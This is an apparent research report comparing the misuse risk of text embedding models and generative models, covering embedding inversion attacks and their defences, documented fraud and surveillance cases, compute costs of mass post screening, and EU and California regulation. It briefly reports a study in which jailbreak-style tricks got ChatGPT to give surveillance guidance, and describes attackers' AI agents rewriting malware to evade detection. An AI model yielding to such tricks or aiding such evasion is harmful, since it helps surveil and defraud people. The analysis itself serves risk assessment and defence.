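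The two collections don't need to share any texts. In tests on Wikipedia passages, the translated vector was closer to the right target than to any of 8,191 others in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of text embedding models.

Recovering text from the translated vectors worked less well. Jha and colleagues used a separate inversion method on 50 emails from the energy company Enron and asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. With the best pair of models for each dataset, GPT-4o answered yes for 80% of the emails and 67% of tweets. The test is lenient because it counts even slight leaks. One email about an expense report awaiting approval became a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement, which reveals the subject and little else.

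Results on medical records were weaker still. The researchers compared each translated vector with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions and picked the ten closest. When the two embedding models were built on different base models, at least one of the ten was right for 9% to 36% of records. Without translation, the share was 3% to 20%.

Vec2vec also needs many stolen vectors. In one test, it matched vectors with 81% accuracy when given 50,000, but only 1% when given 10,000. Training was unstable and took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the network with a much simpler linear translation and matched 96% to 100% of vectors correctly, using about 26,000 from each model. Each run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Dar didn't try to recover any text, but the clinic shouldn't rely on keeping its embedding model's name secret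 for protection.

### What defences cost

One defence is to add a little random noise to every number in a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured how well search then worked across a range of standard collections, and how well vec2text could still reconstruct the text. Higher search scores are better, and the last column shows how much of the original wording the reconstruction shares.

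| Noise level | Search score (0 to 1) | Overlap with the original (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise to embeddings at a level of 0.01 ruins most reconstructions and lowers the search score by only about 2%. Ten times as much noise makes search useless. For a vector of 768 numbers with a length of 1, noise at 0.01 has a length of about 0.28, while noise at 0.1 has a length of about 2.8, nearly three times that of the original vector.

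Rounding is easier to get right. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number to one of 256 values, so that it fits in 8 bits. Search scores on five collections changed by at most 0.005, while the overlap score fell from 36–63 to 16–27.

Neither defence has been tested against an attacker who prepared for it. The inversion models were trained on vectors without noise or rounding, but an attacker who knew about either defence could train a model on vectors treated the same way. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions a third idea, multiplying all vectors by a secret number, but anyone can cancel this by dividing each vector by its length.

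Such changes also can't hide everything. If the clinic can still search its altered vectors for messages about HIV, a thief with the same embedding model can probably do so too, without reconstructing any of the text.

Access control and encryption avoid this trade-off because they leave the vectors unchanged and so don't reduce search quality. Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the texts they came from. Deleted records need the same protection. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, deleted 500 records from ChromaDB, a common vector database, and found all 500 vectors still on the disk. In a test on 98 Wikipedia biographies, vec2text recovered a quarter of the people's names from deleted vectors. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, and Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute this to the notes being unlike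 the text vec2text was trained on.

The proposed remedy is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key on deletion, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced recovery to zero. It works only if the key is erased, and an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on the disk too.

### Is inversion a misuse of the embedding model?

One reason to count decoding as misuse is that the patients would suffer most if someone decoded the clinic's vectors, and they had no say in how the clinic stored their messages. Another is that the person decoding them would be using an embedding model deliberately, since vec2text runs one on every guess. Some of the harm doesn't require a generative model. Zhu and colleagues predicted details such as nationalities and criminal charges by finding the candidate answer whose embedding was closest to the text's. "Attack" is also a poor description when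 the database company decodes its own customers' vectors, because nobody has broken into anything.

However, an attacker can recover only text that someone has embedded and stored as vectors. If the clinic had stored the messages themselves in the same database, a thief could have read every word, so the vectors leak less than the messages would have. Storing vectors adds risk mainly when people wrongly believe they are safe and protect them less than they would protect the text.

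The tool that rebuilds the text is itself a generative model. Vec2text uses two models of about 235 million weights each, built on the text generator T5. Zhu and colleagues used three sizes of GPT-2 and found that, with enough training data, the larger ones reconstructed more. Generative models can leak text in a similar way. Elaasar and Lopes cite earlier work that reconstructed users' prompts from a generator's next-token probabilities, although few systems would have a reason to store those.

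It seems best to classify such cases by who holds the vectors. An outsider who steals and decodes them is attacking the clinic's system. A company that lawfully holds them and uses an embedding model to decode or search them in ways that go against the patients' interests is misusing the model.

That second case is an exception to the premise that generators can do whatever embedding models can. Someone with only a generator can't read a stranger's vectors. They could convert the generator into an embedding model, but its vectors wouldn't match the stolen ones, and translating between the two would take something like vec2vec and tens of thousands of vectors. Embedding models therefore seem to allow at least one kind of misuse that generators don't, though only by people who already have other people's vectors.

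## What has each kind of model been misused for in practice?

Most evidence of real misuse of language models comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about people they caught using their models to do harm. No company seems to publish similar reports about embedding models, so evidence of their misuse has to come from court cases and accounts of surveillance systems, and these sources are much less specific.

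### Fraud, propaganda and hacking with generators

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which a studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio hired real people for the video calls, which Claude couldn't make. Users paid to keep chatting, but Anthropic gives no figure for their losses.

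OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages, to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports on how much money they might still get from each victim. Their own messages suggest that they made thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't confirm. (The same technology also helps potential victims. CyberScoop reported OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it.)

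Influence operations also use generative models to produce text in bulk. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for videos aimed at rural voters. Anthropic also banned an account behind a commercial platform that ran about a thousand fake social media accounts to influence politics in Malaysia.

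Getting people to read AI-generated propaganda is much harder than generating it. OpenAI banned a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools. On one YouTube channel that OpenAI found, no video from the campaign had more than four views. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other Chinese campaigns, and most of their posts also got little or no response. OpenAI found that the popularity of the accounts posting a text matters more than whether AI wrote it.

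In hacking, generative models do more of the work themselves. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Separately, suspected Russian spies had AI agents check whether security software could detect their malware, and rewrite the malware until it could not. Google has also reported the first attacker it knows of with a zero-day exploit (one that uses a software flaw the software's makers don't yet know about) that it believes AI helped develop. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale".

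Anthropic's cases also include weapons engineers in Yemen who used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. They test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. Nonconsensual sexual images are another well-known abuse of generative AI, but people make them with image generators, so they don't help compare the two kinds of language model.

An embedding model couldn't have replaced the generative model in any of these schemes, because each one needed messages, stories or code. It might have helped with side tasks, such as searching stolen data. One suspected ShinyHunters member sold access to a searchable collection of stolen French records, including about 400,000 from a telecoms company. But Anthropic describes this as a conventional database, which is enough for looking up a name or a bank account number.

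OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that offenders mostly add AI to schemes they already run, and that more of them now use several models together. An embedding model could therefore be part of a scheme publicly known for using ChatGPT.

### Generators that sort and score people

In several surveillance cases reported by Anthropic, Claude mostly read and sorted text. One account, which Anthropic connects to the surveillance company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned the authors' likely demographic group, location and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each answer. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot.

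A probable contractor for the Chinese government used Claude to score news and social media content for political sensitivity, at a rate of 15 to 30 or more articles a day. An Iranian unit used Claude in analyzing 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts. Another operation, aligned with the Chinese government, targeted Uyghurs in Syria. It collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to turn them into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment as informants. The profiles covered money problems, and the operation looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. Claude then drafted messages to the targets in Syrian Arabic.

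Some of this closely matches the misuses that Cohere lists for its embeddings, especially inferring people's group identity. An embedding model with a trained classifier could have done part of the sorting. These cases therefore support the premise that generators can do what embedding models can, and they show that real offenders choose generators for such work, probably because generators are more convenient. The S2T account didn't need thousands of labelled posts to train a classifier, and the operation in Syria could use one model for both the profiles and the messages.

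### Text classifiers in censorship and monitoring

Governments were using computers to sort citizens' posts before ChatGPT existed, so these systems are a good place to look for misuse of text encoders. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reviews published accounts of several such systems. Russia's Oculus project detects restricted material online and monitors people who share it. Iranian agencies have used language-processing tools to estimate public opinion.

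OpenAI has reported two more examples. In February 2025 it banned accounts from China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding posts about human rights protests. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) calls this operation "Peer Review". In 2026 OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to design a system for watching "key persons" on social media. The system would collect their posts, run "large-scale semantic analysis" on their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but not on collecting it.

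| System | Stage | What is known about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Oculus (Russia) | In use | Automated text detection, type not stated |
| Opinion tools (Iran) | In use | Language processing, type not stated |
| Protest monitoring tool ("Peer Review") | In development | ChatGPT helped debug the code; the tool's own model is not stated |
| "Key persons" system (China) | Request for a design | "Semantic analysis", type not stated |
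| S2T platform | Pilot | Claude, a generator |
| News monitoring by a Chinese contractor | In use | Claude, a generator |

None of these descriptions identifies an embedding model. "Semantic analysis" may involve one, but a generator can also analyse meaning. Oculus may well include a text encoder, since many text classifiers are built on encoders, but it could also rely on lists of forbidden words. The evidence shows that governments use automated text analysis against their citizens, but not how much of that analysis relies on embedding models.

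Evidence on the automated screening of people is even less direct. Hussain mentions SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that used communication metadata from 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely individuals were to have links to terrorism. Metadata records facts such as who called whom, so a text encoder would have had little text to process.

Generators can also help people build monitoring systems that run on other models. Between March and May 2026, Hussain gave ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance, and it provided substantial guidance for 33 of them. It did the same for 40 of 55 other requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards. The two sets covered different tasks, so the difference in results is weak evidence of how well the tricks worked. Some requests were for ordinary technical jobs, such as building a face recognition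 system with several cameras. If an official uses ChatGPT to write software that sorts posts with an encoder, both kinds of model contribute to the harm, but only OpenAI has a chance of noticing.

### Face recognition

The clearest harm from an encoder comes from models that process photographs. Clearview AI, an American company, sells face recognition mainly to police and national security agencies. The Upper Tribunal, in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describe how the service works:

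1. Programs called crawlers search the public web for photographs of faces and download them, along with information such as the web address.
2. Software turns each face into a vector and stores it in a database of tens of billions of images.
3. A customer uploads a photograph of someone they want to identify, and the software turns that face into a vector too.
4. The service compares this vector with the stored ones and returns possible matches.

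The web addresses can then lead the customer to a name. This is the same kind of search that a retriever performs on text, and it doesn't have to generate anything. Because so large a database contains many similar faces, the results are only possible matches. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a billion, a search of 30 billion images would return about 30 wrong matches.

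In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents in this way and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview won its first appeal in 2023, when a tribunal decided that the relevant data protection law did not cover the company's work for foreign governments. By then, the database was growing by about 75 million images a day, according to Panopticon's *Clearview*.

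The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and confirmed that the ICO had the power to act. But it did not decide whether the fine should stand (RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, 2026). Clearview then got permission to appeal again (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The hearing is listed for 19 to 21 October 2026, more than four years after the fine (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview argues that its technology doesn't monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

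Clearview AI also faces claims in the United States over its use of people's photographs. A federal appeals court threw out a settlement whose benefits it considered "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

People disagree about whether Clearview's business is misuse, since police can use its product to find murderers as well as protesters. Hussain's review cites research on clearer cases, in which governments used face recognition to repress ethnic groups and political opponents. It also mentions the arrest of a Black man in the United States after a wrong match, which was an accident rather than misuse.

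Face recognition refutes the general idea that a model can't do serious harm if it outputs only vectors. It is weaker evidence about text encoders, for two reasons:

- **Faces identify people better than most texts do.** A person's face changes slowly, and it looks much the same at a wedding and at a protest. The same person's writing can vary greatly between a job application and a forum post.
- **The models have different training.** Developers train face encoders to tell individuals apart, but they train most text encoders to match subjects. The closest equivalent to a face encoder is an embedding model trained on writing style, like the ones that Agarwal and colleagues tested.

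No company seems to offer an equivalent of Clearview for writing style, which would search billions of posts by named people. The experiments on deanonymisation suggest it could work to some extent, but nobody has shown how accurate it would be with so many authors.

### What it costs to screen 100 million posts

The strongest practical reason to expect text encoders in mass surveillance is their price. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition:

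$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

Suppose a censor wants to check 100 million posts of 100 tokens each, which is 10 billion tokens. An encoder with 0.4 billion weights, about the size of the larger ModernBERT, needs 2 × 0.4 billion × 10 billion operations, or 8 × 10¹⁸. A generator with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 × 10²¹, which is 175 times as many.

We can convert this to dollars by assuming that a rented graphics processor performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Actual speeds and rental prices vary, but the ratio between the two models' costs stays the same if both use the hardware equally well.

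| Method | Operations | Time on one processor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder reads every post | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 22 hours | $44 |
| Generator reads every post | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 162 days | $7,800 |
| Encoder reads every post, generator reads the 1% it flags | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 61 hours | $122 |

A government could easily afford any of these once. The difference matters more if 100 million new posts arrive every day, because the encoder would then cost about $16,000 a year and the generator about $2.8 million. A state could still afford the generator, but most private stalkers and small companies could not.

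The saving hardly matters for smaller jobs. If the 155,216 tweets in the Iranian case averaged 100 tokens each, the same large generator could process them all in about six hours for $12. This may be another reason the operations Anthropic found didn't use an encoder.

The generator's figures are also too low because they leave out the instructions it reads and the answers it writes. If the censor adds 100 tokens of instructions to every post, the reading cost doubles. He can reduce that cost by putting many posts after one set of instructions, as the S2T account did with its batches of 25.

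The ratio of 175 is due more to the models' sizes than to their types. A generator with 0.6 billion weights would need only 1.5 times as many operations as the encoder to read the same posts, while an embedding model with 27 billion weights, like the largest Harrier, would need 67.5 times as many. A censor could save money by using a small model of either kind, though a small generator may follow his instructions poorly.

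The cheap encoder makes more mistakes, and when most posts are harmless, even a low error rate produces many false flags. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million posts criticise the government, and a classifier built on the encoder catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of all other posts. It would flag 9,000 critical posts and about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged posts would criticise the government.

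Using a generator to recheck the flagged posts could remove most of the false alarms for about $78. But it wouldn't check the 1,000 critical posts that the encoder missed. Many of these would probably be sarcastic or use code words that weren't in the classifier's training examples. "Another triumph for our wise leaders", posted during a power cut, may get an embedding close to that of sincere praise. A large generator is more likely to detect the sarcasm, particularly if its prompt mentions the power cut.

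How much these errors matter depends on what the censor does with the flagged posts. If he only hides them, he may not care that a million are harmless, and the encoder is enough. If he plans to arrest the people who wrote them, he needs a person or a better model to check the results first.

### What the record leaves out

There are far more documented cases of misuse for generators than for text encoders, but misuse of a hosted generator is also easier to detect, because the company hosting it can see what customers ask for. Anthropic, for example, used automated safeguards and its own investigators to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can monitor a text encoder in this way once someone has downloaded it and runs it privately. An encoder with 0.4 billion weights takes up less than a gigabyte and runs on an ordinary laptop.

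Even for generators, the published cases are not a representative sample, so counting them can't show how common each type of misuse is. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Misuse of local models can easily go undetected, as Mali's surveillance system shows. A consultant used Claude to design Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but couldn't switch off the system. The public knows about Claude's role only because he used a hosted generator to write the software. OpenAI learned about the Chinese "cyber special operations" in a similar way, when a user asked ChatGPT to polish reports about them. Those operations involved at least hundreds of staff and used local copies of the Chinese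 generators DeepSeek and Qwen.

These examples also show that people can hide misuse of generators by running them locally. Misuse of encoders is probably even harder to detect, because they are small enough to run almost anywhere and are often one part of a larger system. For example, Lakana 360 can identify a speaker by voice across different SIM cards. Such software commonly turns each voice into a vector, so the platform probably contains an encoder for sound, but Anthropic's description doesn't include that detail.

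Victims are also less likely to notice that an encoder was used against them. A man who loses his savings to a fake girlfriend eventually finds out, and he may go to the police. The FBI issued a public warning after scammers posed as lawyers and FBI officials to rob fraud victims a second time. Someone whose post disappears, or whose name ends up on a list, usually can't tell what kind of software was responsible.

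An invented example shows how much uneven detection could distort the public record. Suppose 1,000 people misuse hosted generators in a year and another 1,000 misuse local encoders. If the companies hosting the generators catch and describe 5% of the misuse, they publish 50 cases. If journalists and courts uncover 0.2% of the encoder misuse, the public hears about two. The record would then contain 25 times as many cases of generator misuse, even though both kinds are equally common.

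The lack of reports is still some evidence. In the surveillance cases, Anthropic could see much of the code Claude wrote, and Anthropic describes databases, browser extensions and local language models but no text embedding models. If embeddings were essential to this kind of surveillance, they would probably have appeared at least once. But these cases only cover people who chose to use a generator, so we can learn little from them about people who built their systems around an encoder.

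OpenAI, Google and Cohere could improve the evidence by publishing the abuse they find among customers who buy embeddings through an API. They would probably catch fewer people than they do among chatbot users, because a request for embeddings reveals little about what the customer will use them for.

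## Do laws and release policies treat embedding models as less risky?

Among laws and AI companies' release policies, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to distinguishing embedding models from generative ones. It puts special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's test for recognising these models excludes most embedding models.

### The European Commission's test

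The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers would find that hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test with two conditions:

- Training the model took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.
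- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The European Commission explains the language condition in paragraph 19. It says that models that generate language can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. The Commission also includes image and video generators because their output is flexible enough for many tasks.

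The Commission's test assesses how general a model is, not how easily it can be misused. The Commission's examples of models outside the category include weather models and chess programs, which are excluded because they do only one thing. A face recognition model would also fail the test, however much computing went into it, although face recognition is the clearest case of harm from an encoder. The test therefore doesn't offer official support for the claim that embedding models are harder to misuse.

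Most of the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have little to do with misuse. The European Commission's FAQ lists documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

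Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech can meet both conditions and still be too narrow to count. A model that does not meet both conditions can count if it is unusually general. A large embedding model might qualify this way because it has many uses on almost any subject, though each use also requires another program.

The Act itself gives some support to the broader reading. One of its explanatory recitals treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision (without human labels). Microsoft's largest Harrier model, with 27 billion parameters, would probably meet that description but fail the language condition. None of the ten worked examples in the guidelines is an embedding model, so the Commission hasn't settled the question.

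The test seems to have stayed the same since July 2025. The draft had suggested a threshold of 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model and still gives 10²³ as the threshold. (It also gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines, which conflict with the Commission's own date and are probably mistakes.)

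### Which embedding models pass

The European Commission suggests a simple estimate for models built on transformers:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because, for each token, reading takes about two operations per weight and adjusting the weights adds about four.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²³? | Normally generates language? |
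|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 0.4 billion | 2 trillion | 5 × 10²¹ | No | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a generator | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Invented generator | 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding model made from the invented generator | 7 billion | 15 trillion, plus contrastive training | Slightly over 6.3 × 10²³ | Yes | No |

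ModernBERT-large is at about one-twentieth of the threshold, so it would fail the test even if it wrote fluently. The Qwen3 generator is just above the threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so an acceptable estimate could put it on either side.

Of the invented 7-billion-weight models, the generator passes the test and the embedding model fails because only the generator meets the language condition. Yet the embedding model builds on all the computing used to train the generator and presumably retains much of what the generator learned. Of the three abilities in the Commission's explanation, it has clearly lost only the ability to communicate.

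The condition "can generate language" is also ambiguous. An embedding model that writes a short text before it embeds, like the one Gong and colleagues built, presumably meets it. A model that could regain the ability to write after a day of fine-tuning is a harder case, because the Commission doesn't specify whether the ability has to exist at release. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

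### Who did the conversion

Two companies could convert the same generative model into an embedding model in the same way and have different legal duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Jina AI made its small embedding model from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, so its threshold would be about 4 × 10²² operations, enough to train the model on 12 trillion tokens. Contrastive training normally uses far fewer.

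A company that converts its own generator is in a different position, because the European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if it has a new name. If Google's Gemini Embedding 2 came from the same run as Gemini, the embedding model would seem to be part of a general-purpose model, and any duty to assess Gemini's systemic risks would extend to it. The Commission doesn't discuss this case, and outsiders probably can't tell which run Google used.

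The one-third rule can miss modifications that need little computing but can significantly affect a model and its risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues. This matters for embedding models. Gong and colleagues' embedding model, for example, could write again after a day of fine-tuning on 32 graphics processors. If each processor performed 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in one of the Commission's examples, the fine-tuning took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the original 4-billion-weight generator would have taken about 9 × 10²³ if it read 36 trillion tokens, so the fine-tuning took less than a thousandth as many.

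### Rules about what people do with a model

The AI Act also has rules for AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and these depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices. Three of them involve work that encoders commonly do:

- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a face recognition database;
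- sorting people by biometric data, such as their faces, to deduce certain protected characteristics;
- identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

Outputting only vectors doesn't exempt a company's model from these bans. A newer ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It concerns generative models because the harm is the generated content itself.

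Recruitment software comes under the Act's "high-risk" rules, which require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Mayer Brown describes draft guidance from May 2026 under which a tool that matches and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions. An employer who ranks CVs by cosine similarity would therefore face the same rules as one who has a chatbot rank them. The rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

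The Act's biometric rules apply more clearly to faces than to writing. Its definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so a court might decide that an embedding of someone's writing style counts. It would be harder to argue that a classifier uses biometric data when it guesses people's religion from the subjects they write about. Someone could therefore use a text embedding model for a kind of profiling that the Act bans when the input is a photograph.

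The AI Act also leaves out some of the most likely offenders. It doesn't cover systems used only for national security, and it puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, such as a stalker who links his former partner's accounts, though he may be breaking other laws.

### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is a thousand times higher than the Commission's. To count as a foundation model, a model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks.

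The definition doesn't mention language. It counts the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so an embedding model made from a large enough generator would meet the compute condition. One could argue that a vector has "generality of output" because it is useful for many tasks, or that it doesn't because it is always the same kind of output.

The question is mostly theoretical for published embedding models. A model with 27 billion weights would have to be trained on about 620 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, 17 times as much text as Qwen3 was trained on. The question could matter if a company made an embedding model from its largest generative model.

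California's law addresses misuse more directly than the Commission's test does, but it covers only catastrophes. It requires large developers to plan for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, for example when a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Unmasking forum users or listing members of a religious minority wouldn't normally reach that level, whether someone used an embedding model or a generative one.

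### BERT and GPT-2

Early release decisions look like better evidence for the claim. Google published BERT's code and weights in late 2018, including a version with about 340 million parameters, and the BERT paper didn't discuss misuse. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam.

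OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages:

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the largest public version |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Size alone doesn't explain why OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-2 than Google was with BERT. OpenAI held back the 355-million-weight version of GPT-2 for three months, though it was about as large as the bigger BERT. Its stated fears were all about generated text. With the final release, OpenAI also published a detector for GPT-2's writing, which was built on the encoder RoBERTa and caught about 95% of the largest model's output.

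But these were decisions by two companies, and other developers didn't share OpenAI's caution about generators. Salesforce published CTRL, a generator with 1.6 billion weights, in September 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Google published T5, with up to 11 billion weights, the following month. The contrast between BERT and GPT-2 mostly reflects OpenAI's beliefs about generators. Nobody seems to have compared the two models' potential for misuse before deciding how to release them.

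In later releases, model type doesn't determine whether companies publish the weights either. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma generators and of the embedding models built from them, but keeps those of Gemini and Gemini Embedding 2 private. OpenAI has published the weights of some generators, including gpt-oss in August 2025, but offers its text-embedding-3 models only through an API. Commercial reasons probably explain OpenAI's choice better than misuse risk does. If it released models according to risk and thought embedding models safer, it would have little reason to withhold them while publishing generators.

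### What the laboratories test

The major laboratories' safety frameworks describe which dangerous abilities they look for and what they do when they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, covers similar dangers along with harmful manipulation. Neither sets out tests for embedding models. (Anthropic's documentation has referred customers who want embeddings to another company, Voyage AI, so its own framework has had little reason to cover them.)

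This is partly because both frameworks concentrate on the most capable models and the most severe harms. Neither tracks deanonymisation or the profiling of minorities for generators either, so the omission doesn't mean that anyone judged embedding models safe in these respects.

Model cards show a clearer difference. Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 3, a family of generators, describes tests for child safety, harmful content and harmful stereotypes. Its card for the first EmbeddingGemma, which Google made from Gemma 3, reports embedding quality scores but no safety tests. OpenAI introduced text-embedding-3 in January 2024 with benchmark scores and prices, but without the kind of system card it publishes for its main generators.

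Some of the usual tests wouldn't make sense for an embedding model because it has no way to refuse a request. In 2023, OpenAI checked how often GPT-4 with image input refused to identify people in photographs. Other tests would be easy to adapt. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user could achieve with the weights. A laboratory could do the same with an embedding model by training it to match texts to authors by writing style, or to regain the ability to generate text. No major laboratory seems to have published such a test.

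## How should misuse risk be compared across kinds of model?

Legal thresholds based on training compute are a poor guide to how people could misuse a model. A better comparison starts with the harm people could do with the model beyond what they could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk and sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

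Kapoor and colleagues count BERT and the image encoder CLIP among the openly released models they wrote about. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, checked one published study of each against the six steps of their framework, and found six of the seven studies incomplete. Most of these kinds of misuse, such as phishing and voice-cloning scams, involve generated material, and the list includes neither deanonymisation nor profiling. The framework therefore needs some adapting before it can compare an encoder with a generator.

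### A procedure for two models

1. Decide whether to compare weights, hosted services or complete systems, and assume the same kind of release for both models.
2. Describe who would misuse the models and what tools these people already have.
3. List the avenues of misuse by the harm they lead to, and use the same list for both models.
4. For each avenue, estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, first without the model and then with it.
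5. Subtract the harm without the model from the harm with it, and add up the results.
6. State how uncertain the estimates are, and date them.

The kind of release can matter more than the kind of model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a model's expected harm by a number for its release conditions. Access through a public API counts as 1 and restricted access as less than 1. Open weights can count as more than 1, because people can copy them, retrain them and strip out safeguards. Suppose an embedding model would cause 10 units of harm through a public API, a generative model would cause 16, and open weights count as 2. An embedding model with open weights would then score 20, higher than the generative model's 16 through the API, only because of how its developer released it.

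Releasing the weights openly probably multiplies misuse risk less for embedding models than for generators. An ordinary embedding model has no refusals to remove, and a company selling embeddings sees little of what its customers intend, so an open release gives up less protection. But it lets people retrain the whole model, for example to match writing styles.

The description of users should include future ones, because developers can't take back open weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Someone could combine today's embedding model with a much better generator in 2030. Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced people, because those models need a lot of computing power. That barrier doesn't apply to an encoder that runs on a laptop.

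Listing misuses by output format would decide the comparison in advance. An embedding model doesn't write phishing emails, fake news or malware, so it would score zero on a list of those items. If the list instead names harms, such as defrauding someone or exposing a pseudonymous critic, both kinds of model can contribute to each one, and the comparison can measure how much they do.

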